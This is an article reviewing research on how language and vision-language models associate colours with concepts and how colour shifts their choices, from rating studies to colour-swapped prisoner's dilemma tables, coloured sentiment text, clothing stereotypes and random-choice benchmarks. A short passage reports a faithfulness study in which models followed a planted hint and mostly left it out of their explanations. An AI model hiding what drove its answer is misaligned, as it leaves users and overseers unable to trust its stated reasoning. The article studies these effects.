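Here *p*ᵢ is the share of a concept's total association that goes to colour *i*. If people associated a concept equally with all 71 colours, *H* would be ln 71, or about 4.26. *H* is lower when a few colours dominate, and the researchers measured specificity as its inverse. GPT-4 agreed with people more closely on specific concepts, and people also agreed more closely with each other on them.

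GPT-4 did worse on abstract concepts overall, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for specificity, so abstractness itself did not seem to be the problem. Love, for instance, is abstract, but people link it with a fairly narrow range of colours. This is encouraging for research on danger, which is also abstract.

However, the 70 concepts didn't include "danger". The closest were "fearful", "angry", "evil" and "safety", and the closest to calm were "peace" and "comfort". The average also covers unrelated concepts such as celery and socks, so it is only indirect evidence of how closely GPT-4 matches people on red and danger.

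To test whether GPT-4V's ratings were good enough to use, Mukherjee and colleagues also coloured bar charts according to them, without a key, and asked 93 students to match four concepts to the four bars. The students chose the intended concept 81% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. An earlier group, whose charts used colours based on people's ratings, did so 66% of the time. This probably doesn't mean that the model's imperfect copy of human ratings works better than the ratings themselves. The earlier group took part online during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers suggest that they may have paid less attention.

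### Is blue sad or calm?

All those students attended one American university, so a model could match them well but match people elsewhere badly. In *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024) used a much larger sample of 12,369 Japanese people, chosen to represent the population by age, gender and region. For each of 17 colours, participants picked one of ten words in each of eight categories, such as tastes, landscapes and emotions.

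The researchers asked six OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the same questions in Japanese. They asked each question 100 times with the words in a different order, so that a tendency to choose the first word would not look like an association. They counted an answer as correct if it was the word that most people had chosen. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. GPT-4o with images did best, with a median accuracy of about 50% over the 136 combinations of colour and category.

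Japanese participants most often associated blue with "sad". The models often chose "calm" or "excited", and none of them chose "sad" most often. "Calm" is not in the paper's English list of emotions. It is probably a translation of 和み, a soothing, relaxed feeling, which appears in the list as "harmony".

The models' association of blue with calm was not simply wrong, since it is close to the international average in the 30-nation survey, though some countries leaned towards sadness. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't match every country, so any claim that a model has "human" colour associations needs to specify which people it matches.

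It is unclear why the models preferred "calm". Their mostly English training data might explain why they departed from Japanese answers, but a model should also learn the link with sadness from English text, where "feeling blue" means feeling sad. Training on people's preferences might favour pleasant answers over gloomy ones, but the study did not test this.

For red, the Japanese participants chose "angry" and "excited" about equally often, while most of the models leaned more towards "angry". Compared with this sample, the models tended to describe red more negatively and blue more positively. Those associations, if they affected the models' choices, would favour a blue button more than the participants' associations would.

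The models' answers also varied less than people's. Fukushima and colleagues measured variation with entropy, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for concepts, and found a median of about 1.9 for people, roughly what a vote split evenly among seven words would give. With ten words to choose from, the most popular word on a question with that entropy received at most about 45% of the votes. A randomly chosen participant would therefore have picked it less than half the time, which makes GPT-4o's 50% look less poor.

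Part of this difference arises because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which removes most of the variation. Developers often allow more randomness in ordinary use. But the result still points to a real difference between matching a population's most common answer and matching the spread of its answers. If 40% of people called blue sad and 30% called it calm, a model that always answered "sad" would agree with the largest group but represent the population badly.

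Newer models generally did better, but GPT-4o did worse on emotions than an earlier version of GPT-4 with image input. All the models did poorly on shades of blue and purple, often no better than chance, while GPT-4o did well on red. A study that tests only red could therefore overstate how closely a model's associations match people's.

### Do larger models or images help?

Ishikura and Arase (2026) tested far more words in *言語モデルにおける語と色の連想関係のアライメント* ("Alignment of word–colour associations in language models"). They took 6,298 English words from Mohammad's lexicon for which at least half of the annotators had chosen the same colour. They asked 19 models which colour went with each word, and ranked eleven colour names by the probability the model gave them. The paper is from a Japanese conference without peer review.

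Their measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

*N* is the number of words, and *r*ᵢ is the position of the colour people chose in the model's ranking for word *i*. A model scores 1 for a word if it ranks that colour first, 1/2 if second, and 1/3 if third. Ranking the colours at random would give an average of about 0.27.

Ishikura and Arase tested whether training on images helps by comparing three text-only models with VLMs built on the same kind of language model. All six scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The VLM scored slightly higher for Llama 3 and Phi-4 and slightly lower for Qwen2.5, so the VLMs had no consistent advantage.

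Mukherjee and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen-3-VL matched people better than Qwen-3, but the two experiments tested different things. Ishikura and Arase tested every model on colour words in text, so their VLMs did not see any colours. Qwen-3-VL received a patch as well as a hex code, which gave it more information about the colour it was rating. Together, the results suggest that learning from images does little for a model's knowledge of what "red" goes with, but that seeing a colour can help the model apply that knowledge to a particular shade. GPT-4V's results fit this only partly. It did best with both a patch and a code, but with a patch alone it was not reliably better than GPT-4 with the code.

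Model size didn't have a consistent effect either. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people more closely than smaller ones did, but the larger Llama 3.1 agreed less closely. In ColorBench, though, larger models were generally better at questions about colour. A model can apparently get better at recognising red without its associations with red becoming more like people's.

Ishikura and Arase found closer agreement between models and people for concrete words (0.57) than for abstract ones (0.48). Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar gap, but it disappeared once they accounted for how specific a concept's colours were. Specificity may also explain Ishikura and Arase's newer result, since even among words for which half the annotators agreed on a colour, some have a much more obvious colour than others.

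*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compares models like CLIP with people in a game where players match words to colours on a board. The models usually got the broad colour right for things like bananas and pumpkins, but rarely matched the particular shades people agreed on. They also made some larger mistakes, such as choosing green for wheat and pink for feminism.

For some words, including "apple" and "toad", these models chose the same unrelated blue square. So if a model picks the blue one of two buttons, it might be because it associates blue with calm, or because it defaults to blue when nothing else decides the choice. Asking it about several unrelated concepts would help to distinguish these explanations, because a default would produce blue for most of them.

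Models also don't seem to pick up every link that people make between the senses, so finding one human association in a model doesn't show that it has the others. Most people match the invented word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef reported in 2025 that two versions of CLIP did not do this consistently. Alper and Averbuch-Elor had earlier found signs of the effect in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so the evidence is mixed. Colour associations may be easier to learn because web pages often show red next to words about danger, while few captions connect the sound of a word with a shape.

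### From stating an association to acting on it

So far, the experimenters have mostly asked models for associations directly. Colour metaphors are a slightly harder test, because understanding them means using the association. "Green with envy", for example, uses a colour to describe a feeling that has none. AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) discusses a study by Guilbeault and colleagues that compares how colour-seeing people, colour-blind people, painters and language models handle such metaphors. Like the earlier research on colour blindness, this comparison helps to separate the effects of language from those of experience. It extends the range of experience to painters, who work with colour every day, and models trained only on text, which have had no visual input.

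To test more directly whether colour associations affect performance on other tasks, Ishikura and Arase changed the associations. They trained three models further on the colours people had chosen for words, which raised the models' mean reciprocal rank from about 0.51 to 0.65 on words outside the training set. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on colours that people did not associate with the words. They then gave all the versions two tests of recognising emotions in text and one of understanding metaphors.

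The models trained on people's colours did better than those trained on the wrong colours in all nine comparisons. This is some evidence that the content of the associations matters, since both versions had practised the same kind of task. But the models trained on people's colours beat the original models, which had no extra training, in only six. On metaphors, Gemma 3 improved from 47.1% to 52.3%, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 41.4% to 38.8%. The extra training may have harmed Qwen2.5-VL's performance in general, and the right colours only partly made up for it. Several of the other differences were very small, including one of 0.2 percentage points on a test with 481 examples.

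This experiment shows that a model's colour associations can have some effect on judgements that don't mention colour. All three tests had correct answers and used only text. None of the models had to choose between a red option and a blue one, so we can't infer from the results how much an association would affect such a choice.

A simple invented model of the button choice shows what is missing. Suppose that *a* is how strongly a VLM associates each colour with danger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The log-odds of choosing blue, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of blue divided by the probability of red, could then be:

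$$\ln\frac{P(\text{blue})}{P(\text{red})}=b+w\,(a_{\text{red}}-a_{\text{blue}})$$

In this formula, *w* is how much the association with danger affects the choice, and *b* covers everything else that favours the blue button, such as its position. Suppose the VLM rates red at 0.9 for danger and blue at 0.1, and *b* is 0. If *w* is 0, it chooses blue half the time, even though it strongly associates red with danger. If *w* is 2, the log-odds of choosing blue are 1.6, so it chooses blue about 83% of the time.

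Rating studies measure *a*. Their results can predict which way a choice would shift if danger affected it, but measuring *w* requires observing the choices. The value of *w* could also change with context, as the meaning of a colour does for people. A model that associates red with both danger and love would need a separate weight for each, so a high rating for danger may not predict the direction of the shift.

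A rating is most useful when the task resembles the question that produced it. GPT-4V's ratings worked for the bar charts because the students were also deciding which colour suited which concept. Pressing a button is a different kind of task. Mukherjee and colleagues also warn that a model whose ratings match people's may arrive at them in quite a different way.

A VLM that changes its choice after someone recolours a button may have misread the picture rather than applied a colour association. Liang and colleagues took 493 pictures, each with a question whose answer didn't depend on colour, and made nine recoloured versions of each. GPT-4o answered correctly on the original and all nine versions for only 46.2% of the pictures, or 69.9% when it reasoned step by step. InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, scored 86.2%. Some of the failures were on pictures that the model would have got wrong in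 any colour, but the large differences between models suggest that recolouring caused some models to make errors. Unnatural colours can make objects harder to recognise, whatever those colours mean.

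## Can colour alone change a model's judgement or decision?

Recolouring a picture may change a model's answer simply because the new colours make the picture harder to read. A colour-swap test reduces this problem by exchanging the colours of two options and keeping everything else fixed, which is the hard part. Both versions contain the same two colours, so if the model's choices differ, the reason should be which option had which colour.

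### What the test has to hold fixed

Suppose that a VLM presses the blue button in 80% of trials. If the blue button was always on the right, the model may just prefer the right. Exchanging the colours gives both arrangements, which separates the two explanations, as with these three invented models:

| | Chooses blue when it is on the right | Chooses blue when it is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Model that favours blue | 80% | 80% |
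| Model that favours the right | 80% | 20% |
| Model that favours both | 90% | 60% |

Averaging each row gives a preference for blue of 80%, 50% and 75%. The gap between the columns comes from position. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) use a similar check in *Visual Persuasion*, where they ask VLMs to choose between two pictures. They show each pair in both orders and flag any choice that changes.

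Exchanging red and blue can also change how bright each option is. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a formula for this. In W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, the brightness of a colour runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

$$L=0.2126R+0.7152G+0.0722B$$

*R*, *G* and *B* are the amounts of red, green and blue light, each between 0 and 1. Pure green has a luminance of 0.72, pure red 0.21 and pure blue 0.07. On a white page, a pure blue button therefore contrasts more with its background than a pure red one, and a model might choose it for that reason. A researcher could darken the red to RGB (158, 0, 0), which has about the same luminance as pure blue. But the weights in the formula are based on human vision, and an image encoder may respond to the three colours differently, so repeating the test with several shades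 is safer.

The wording also has to stay the same, because an instruction that mentions a colour, or a label that changes along with the colour, could itself change the model's choice.

Even a careful swap doesn't show why colour mattered. Red's association with danger and its salience can have opposite effects on a model's choice, which could cancel out and make the model look indifferent to colour. They can also have the same effect, for example when the task is to find the hazard in a picture. Testing a third colour helps. If a model chooses blue over red, and also chooses an orange as noticeable as the red over red, it is probably avoiding red.

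### A prisoner's dilemma in red and green

The clearest colour-swap test of a decision is by Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*. Six VLMs played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Ong stated the payoffs as dollars lost:

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
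|---|---|---|
| Model chooses C | Both lose $1 | Model loses $5, other loses $0 |
| Model chooses D | Model loses $0, other loses $5 | Both lose $3 |

Whatever the other player does, the model loses less by choosing D. But if both players reason this way, each loses $3, whereas each would lose only $1 if both cooperated. In a repeated game, a player may do better by cooperating at first and hoping that the other player does too. So a sensible player could choose either option, even though the two are not equivalent.

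The models received the payoff table as an image. In one version, Ong shaded the cell for mutual cooperation green and the cell for mutual defection red, and swapped the colours in the other. The numbers and their positions stayed the same, and the two mixed outcomes had no shading. The prompt used the letters C and D instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect", and required a single-letter reply.

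Each model played 1,000 rounds with each version. The prompt described the game as repeated but always stated that there were no earlier rounds, so these were really 1,000 separate answers to the same question about a first move. The models defected this many times:

| Model | Temperature | Defections when mutual defection was red | Defections when mutual defection was green | Change in percentage points | φ | *p* |
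|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 13 | 82 | 6.9 | 0.16 | < 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.0 | 17 | 21 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 380 | 964 | 58.4 | 0.62 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.7 | 408 | 463 | 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.013 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.7 | 30 | 123 | 9.3 | 0.17 | < 0.001 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (11B) | 0.7 | 582 | 600 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

All six models defected more often when mutual defection was green. The difference was small enough to be chance for Claude and LLaMA, but statistically significant for the other four. Gemini went from usually cooperating to almost always defecting when the two colours were swapped.

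The phi coefficient (φ) measures how strongly the colours and the choices are related. With equal numbers of rounds for each version, it is:

$$\varphi=\frac{p_{\text{green}}-p_{\text{red}}}{2\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}}$$

Here *p* is the share of rounds in which the model defected with each version, and *p̄* is the average of the two shares. The same change in percentage points gives a larger φ when *p̄* is close to 0 or 1. This is why GPT-4o has a much larger φ than Qwen2.5-VL, although their changes in percentage points are similar. GPT-4o hardly ever defected, so its rise of 6.9 points was a sixfold increase.

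Ong concludes that priming changed defection rates by only about 5 to 10%, and so may not matter much in some uses. This is a fair summary for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, but not for Gemini, whose rate changed by 58 points, the largest effect in the study. The 5 to 10% figure also fits a separate experiment in the same paper, in which models played after seeing pictures of kind or aggressive people.

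The two experiments also affected different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku defected in about 3 of 200 rounds after a picture of a kind person and 14 after one of an aggressive person, but hardly reacted to the shading. Gemini's defection rate changed by only about 5 points with the pictures of people. A model can therefore be sensitive to colour without being easily influenced by everything else in a picture.

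Ong used a single pair of pictures, and acknowledges that this rules out a reliable estimate of how much the effect would vary between pictures. A thousand rounds give a precise estimate for this table, but another font, layout or shade of green might give a different one. Ong also repeated the test on Pixtral without any written explanation of the payoffs, so that it had to read them from the table. Its defections rose from 4 to 81, much as before, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on the written explanation.

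It is also unclear whether the models favoured green or avoided red. Ong didn't report a version with no shading, which would have helped to answer this. Before the colour test, Gemini had defected in all 200 rounds of a version that gave the payoffs in words, with no picture. Compared with that, the table with green cooperation and red defection changed its behaviour most. But the comparison is loose, because adding any picture might have affected its choices.

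Legibility may have contributed too. If the shades were close to pure red and pure green, black numbers would have been easier to read on the green cell. A model that struggled to read the red cell might have relied more on the green one. This probably doesn't explain all of Gemini's 58 points, but it could explain some of the smaller changes. A second test with a light red and an equally light green would show whether legibility mattered.

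Salience is a less likely explanation. If red had drawn the models' attention to a cell and made them favour it, they would have defected more when mutual defection was red, and none did. But green could have been more noticeable than red, since its brightness depends on the exact shade.

The differences between models can't be used to rank them by how much colour affects them, because Ong ran them at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model's answers more random, and Ong used one for models that had almost always made the same choice in the test without a picture. GPT-4o and Gemini ran at 1.3, and three of the others at 0.7. Newer versions have since replaced all six models.

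### Was the shading a message?

People who shade tables often use green for good results and red for bad ones, so a model might reasonably assume that whoever made the table was recommending the green outcome. On this reading, the model was responding to a hint, and "bias" would be the wrong word.

Models sometimes treat a mark as a hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes a test of this in text, without colour. The prompt began with easy multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, and the researchers checked whether the models followed the square on a new question. In one case, a Gemini model calculated that option A was correct but concluded that the user wanted it to pick the marked option.

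*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* also found that models often leave such hints out of their explanations. When the square had changed their answer, the reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, mentioned it between 17% and 35% of the time. The best of the other models did so 3% of the time. A model could therefore treat green shading as a recommendation without mentioning it. The comparison with Ong's table is imperfect because the example questions had shown the models what the square meant. Ong gave no such examples, so the models had to rely on what they had already learned about red and green.

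Red can also work as a mark without meaning anything bad. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) found that drawing a red circle on a picture directed CLIP to whatever was inside it, and did so better than the other markers tested, including boxes and arrows. A red circle usually means "look here", but the models in Ong's experiment moved away from the red cell, so they seem to have responded to the contrast between green as good and red as bad.

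The models could plausibly have read the shading in Ong's table as a message. The prompt told them that the picture showed the payoffs, so they had some reason to treat everything in it as information. The numbers support arguments for both choices, so a hint about which to prefer could be useful. But the shading didn't change what anyone would lose, and nobody had told the models that it was advice. A careful player might have noticed the colours and still decided from the numbers.

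The association still matters under this reading, because a model can interpret green as "recommended" only if it has learned that people use green that way. Both sides can accept that the association changed the decision. They disagree about whether using it was reasonable.

An experiment could test whether a model deliberately reads the colours as a hint or is influenced by them in a less controlled way. The prompt could state that a computer had picked the shading at random. A model that had been following a hint should then ignore the colours, and any remaining effect would be harder to defend. Ong had the models reply with one letter, so there was no reasoning to examine, and the countermeasures in the colour test only hid parts of the picture from Pixtral. For now, the result shows that colour alone can change a decision, but it is unclear whether Gemini made a mistake.

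### Coloured words and the tone of a sentence

In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested how colour affects a VLM's judgement of tone. They made pictures of sentences such as "The new system is excellent but has terrible design", coloured individual words according to whether they were good or bad, and asked models to call each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Colouring words this way is less common than shading a table to mark good and bad outcomes.

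The researchers used 100 short sentences, each containing both positive and negative words, and produced 37 versions of each sentence. One version was entirely black on white. In the other 36, they coloured either the positive or the negative words in one of six hues (red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta) at one of three intensities. The words and their positions never changed.

They scored a positive answer as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The bias for a colour condition *c* is the average score in that condition minus the average for the black version:

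$$B_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-k_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of sentences, *s*ᵢ is the score for sentence *i* in that condition and *k*ᵢ is its score in black. With 100 sentences, a bias of +0.42 could mean that 42 answers moved one step towards positive, or that 21 moved all the way from negative to positive.

Ide and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each one they reported the largest bias in either direction, and the range between the two. They also ran the same 37 versions on 100 longer sentences, in which the positive words were in one half and the negative words in the other:

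| Model | Largest positive bias, short sentences | Largest negative bias, short sentences | Range, short sentences | Range, long sentences | Half of the long sentence that answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Second (100%) |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 | First (93%) |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 | First (97%) |
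| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | Second (100%) |

A model that called every sentence positive in one condition and every sentence negative in another would have a range of 2, the largest possible. Qwen2-VL's range of 0.90 is nearly half that, while LLaVA-Mistral's judgements barely changed. All four models are small and date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of the effect's size in current models.

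The researchers calculated the ranges from the most extreme results across 36 coloured conditions, so a typical condition must have had a smaller effect. This method also tends to exaggerate the effect of colour symbolism. A slight change to a picture can tip a borderline answer either way for no meaningful reason, and the most extreme of 36 such changes will be some way from zero even if colour symbolism plays no part. That could easily account for LLaVA-Mistral's range of 0.04, but it is a poor explanation for a range of 0.90, especially as Ide and colleagues report that stronger colours tended to produce larger shifts in Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2.

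A bigger problem is that a coloured word stands out from the black words around it. Qwen2-VL showed its largest positive bias when the positive words were green or blue, and its largest negative bias when the negative words were red. These results fit the usual colour symbolism, but they would also occur if the model gave more weight to any coloured word, since one condition drew attention to "excellent" and the other to "terrible". The better comparison is between versions that colour the same word red and then green, whereas the conditions with the largest biases differed in both the word coloured and the colour used.

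Another experiment by Ide and colleagues shows that salience can affect answers without any colour. They gave the models a question and a passage in one picture, with a wrong but related word in black and the rest of the text in grey. As they lightened the grey from nearly black to nearly white, the share of answers containing the wrong word rose from 24% to 36% for IDEFICS2 and from 19% to 25% for LLaVA-Vicuna.

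For Qwen2-VL it rose only from 4% to 6%. Qwen2-VL reacted most to coloured words but was least misled by a word that merely stood out, which is some evidence that its reaction to colour involved more than salience. But the two tasks are very different, and Qwen2-VL was also the only one of the four models that could do the question-answering task reasonably well, scoring about 0.75 out of 1 while the others scored about 0.05. Its ability to find the right answer may explain why a conspicuous wrong one rarely misled it.

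The colours also differed in brightness. The researchers set the strength of a colour by its numerical value, and acknowledge that this doesn't give every hue the same contrast. Their strongest red, green and blue had RGB values of (136, 0, 0), (0, 136, 0) and (0, 0, 136). By the W3C formula, that green is more than three times as bright as the red and about ten times as bright as the blue. Green words would therefore have contrasted more with the black words around them. Brightness can't be the whole explanation, because blue words, the darkest of the three, also made Qwen2-VL's answers more positive.

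On the long sentences, most models seemed to follow a simpler rule. Qwen2-VL always answered with the tone of the sentence's second half, and its range fell from 0.90 to zero. Ide and colleagues conclude that colour matters when good and bad words are mixed together, but is secondary when the sentence has a clear structure.

IDEFICS2 doesn't fit this conclusion. Its range rose from 0.52 to 0.78, although 93% of its answers matched the tone of the first half. The two figures are compatible if a few colour conditions changed many answers and the rest changed hardly any, since the range reflects only the extremes. Even so, a clear structure did not reliably protect this model from colour's influence.

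### Does CLIP place red near "bad"?

To find out where these effects might come from, Ide and colleagues examined CLIP. They made pictures that each showed one of six words ("warm", "cold", "safe", "dangerous", "good" or "bad") and gradually changed the text colour through the full range of hues. They then projected CLIP's vector for each picture onto four lines to measure where it lay between opposites: "good" and "bad", "safe" and "dangerous", "warm" and "cold", and "happy" and "sad".

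Changing the text's colour moved CLIP's vector along these lines even though the word stayed the same. Several words moved in a similar way, which suggests that hue had its own effect. The changes were clearest for good/bad and happy/sad, and smaller but still systematic for safe/dangerous, the pair most relevant to a red button.

On the line from bad to good, the pictures scored highest when the text was around green and lowest when it was near blue. Green's high score fits the usual symbolism, but blue's low score is surprising if you expect red to be the bad colour. If a VLM judged the two buttons by this measure alone, it would have a reason to avoid the blue one.

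This result also conflicts with Qwen2-VL's behaviour, since blue positive words made its answers more positive. CLIP's associations can't fully explain that behaviour, and Ide and colleagues warn against treating them as the mechanism in every VLM they tested. Qwen2-VL's language model may associate blue with different things, or its image encoder may represent colours differently from CLIP's.

Brightness is another possible explanation. Blue is the darkest of the pure hues, and the low point for "good" was close to it. If the test changed only the hue setting, the text would have become much darker as it approached blue, and CLIP might have been responding to the darkness as much as to the hue. Repeating the test with hues of equal luminance would show how much of the dip remains.

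The title *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* therefore describes Qwen2-VL's most negative result better than it describes CLIP's results. The study gives good evidence that changing the colour of words can change how a model judges the text. The evidence that the colours' meanings cause this is weaker, and the CLIP test is evidence against any simple ranking with red at the bottom.

### People in red, white and blue

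Clothing colour could also affect how a model describes the wearer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, tested this with 18,360 generated portraits of people in 102 occupations. The portraits showed men and women of six racial groups, with versions in white, red and blue clothes. The researchers asked eight VLMs to "Describe this person objectively."

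Choi and colleagues scored the descriptions for warmth (how friendly and sincere the person sounded) and competence (how capable they sounded). All eight models described people in the red pictures as more competent and less warm than people in the blue ones. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.2, InstructBLIP, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. An ordinary measure of positive and negative sentiment showed a significant difference between red and blue in only four of the eight models.

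Less warmth for red would fit its links with threat and aggression, and more competence would fit its association with power. But colour wasn't the only thing that could change between the pictures. Choi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, to turn a picture of someone in white into a new version in red or blue. They told it not to change the pose or background, but it had considerable freedom to redraw the picture. They acknowledge that facial expression, brightness and posture may have influenced the results. The blue pictures were also darker than the white ones, with about 5% less red and green, while the red pictures had about 3% less green and 2% less blue.

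Some of the apparent stereotype could also come from the program that scored the descriptions. This program, which was separate from the model, converted each description into a vector and compared it with the vectors for words such as "friendly" and "capable". An accurate mention of a red jacket puts the word "red" in the description, and the program may place "red" closer to "capable" than it places "blue". The procedure Choi and colleagues describe has no step for removing colour words, so two descriptions could score differently even if they differed only in the clothes they mentioned.

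The opposite results for warmth and competence may be partly a product of the arithmetic. In the vectors, words for warmth and words for competence are somewhat similar, and the researchers corrected for the overlap:

$$\text{warmth}=\frac{s_w-d\,s_c}{1-d^2},\qquad \text{competence}=\frac{s_c-d\,s_w}{1-d^2}$$

Here *s*_w and *s*_c are the description's similarity to the warm words and to the competent words, and *d* is the similarity between those two sets of words. If *d* is 0.6 and a description's similarity to the competent words rises by 0.10 while its similarity to the warm words stays the same, its competence score rises by about 0.16 and its warmth score falls by about 0.09. The correction is legitimate, but because of it, "more competent" and "less warm" may not be independent findings.

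The differences were also small. Choi and colleagues report *t*-statistics, which grow with the number of pictures as well as the size of the difference. The design gives 6,120 pairs of red and blue pictures. Dividing each *t*-statistic by the square root of that number gives a difference in competence of about 0.05 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the model. The differences in warmth were about the same size, and a person reading two descriptions would probably not notice either difference.

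The study by Choi and colleagues therefore adds less to the evidence than one would expect from the number of pictures. The consistent direction of the results across eight models is still worth following up, perhaps by recolouring only the clothes and replacing colour words with a neutral word before scoring.

### What is known about newer models

The models in these three studies are now old. Later research shows that newer models still react to appearance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of colours' meanings. Cherep and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of products, houses, hotels and people more appealing. The edits raised the probability that a VLM would choose a picture by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, averaged over nine models that included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the edits could change lighting, backgrounds and objects at once, so the effect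 of colour alone is unknown.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, changed only the background colour of an item on a web page. With either a red or a green background, GLM-4.1V clicked the item more than twice as often as with the original background. If red had mainly signalled danger and green safety, the two colours should have had opposite effects. This model seems to have clicked more on whatever stood out.

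## What does a model choose when the instruction leaves the choice open?

The web agents that clicked more on coloured items were looking for the "best" product, hotel or news story, but their instructions didn't define "best". The same preference for blue would mean something different if the instruction were "choose one", and something different again if it were "choose at random".

A model told to "choose at random" between two buttons should press each about half the time over many trials, so one that presses blue 80% of the time isn't following the instruction. A model told to "choose one" can press blue every time and still follow the instruction. "Choose the best" requires a judgement, and if the person hasn't said what they value, the model has to supply its own standard. It might pick blue because blue looks calmer, which would answer the question, though perhaps not as the person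 would have.

A request to choose one item is easy to confuse with a request to choose at random. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, for cases where the user asks it to pick, choose, name or suggest a single item, such as a colour or a city. Under this prompt, the model should apply any criterion the user gives and break remaining ties at random. It therefore treats "choose one" as "choose at random" whenever the options tie. A developer may want this so that thousands of users don't all get the same suggestion, but a user who says "choose one" hasn't asked for a random choice.

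### Asking for a random choice

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RandomBench, a set of 200 items that mostly ask a model to choose at random between supposedly equivalent options. Half are text only, such as tossing a coin, and half include a picture, such as four roses in a row. The researchers ran each item 50 times on each of seven models at a temperature of 1.0. They switched off the models' reasoning, so each reply was meant to contain only the choice.

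They summarised each set of choices with three measures. If there are *K* options and the model chooses option *k* in a share *p*ₖ of the trials, these are:

$$\mathrm{RI}=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k,\qquad \mathrm{BII}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln(K\,p_k),\qquad \mathrm{BCI}=\max_k p_k-\frac{1}{K}$$

The randomness index (RI) is the entropy of the choices divided by its largest possible value. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always chooses the same option. The bias intensity index (BII) measures how far the choices are from an even split, and the bias consistency index (BCI) is how far the favourite option exceeds its fair share. Here are some invented results for an item with four options:

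| Choices out of 50 | RI | BII | BCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 38, 4, 4, 4 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 25, 25, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 13, 13, 12, 12 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In this example, the model with an RI of 0.59 still chose one option 76% of the time. The model that split its choices between two options had a weaker favourite but a lower RI, because it never chose the other two. For a single item, BII is (1 − RI) × ln *K*, so a model that does badly on both measures has failed only one test. Even a perfectly fair chooser would average an RI of about 0.98 over 50 choices, because chance rarely produces an exactly even split.

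All seven models scored well below that. These are their average RIs, with prompts in English and Chinese:

| Model | Pictures, English | Pictures, Chinese | Text, English | Text, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
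| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Zheng and colleagues call this failure to spread choices "stochastic collapse" and conclude that pictures make it worse. In English, all seven models were less random with pictures than with text. In Chinese, only four were, and the averages for pictures and text were both about 0.41. The picture and text items also covered different choices, so even the English results don't show how adding a picture affects the same choice.

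They also report that more capable models tended to be less random, which they attribute to training that makes models more consistent. That is plausible, but they tested one model from each of seven companies, and those models differ in many other ways. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

A model gives each possible reply a probability, and at a temperature of 1.0 the program draws a reply according to those probabilities. If training has left "B" with a probability of 0.95, "B" will come up about 95% of the time, even if the prompt asks for a random choice. Each of the 50 trials also starts afresh, with no record of how often the model has already chosen "B".

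*B-score* (2025) compares asking a model the same question in separate conversations with asking it repeatedly in one conversation. On questions that called for a random choice, GPT-4o's answers were distributed differently when it could see its earlier ones. RandomBench's results therefore apply better to a program that requests one choice at a time than to an agent that makes many choices in one session. They also give little information about a model that is allowed to reason first or use a random-number generator.

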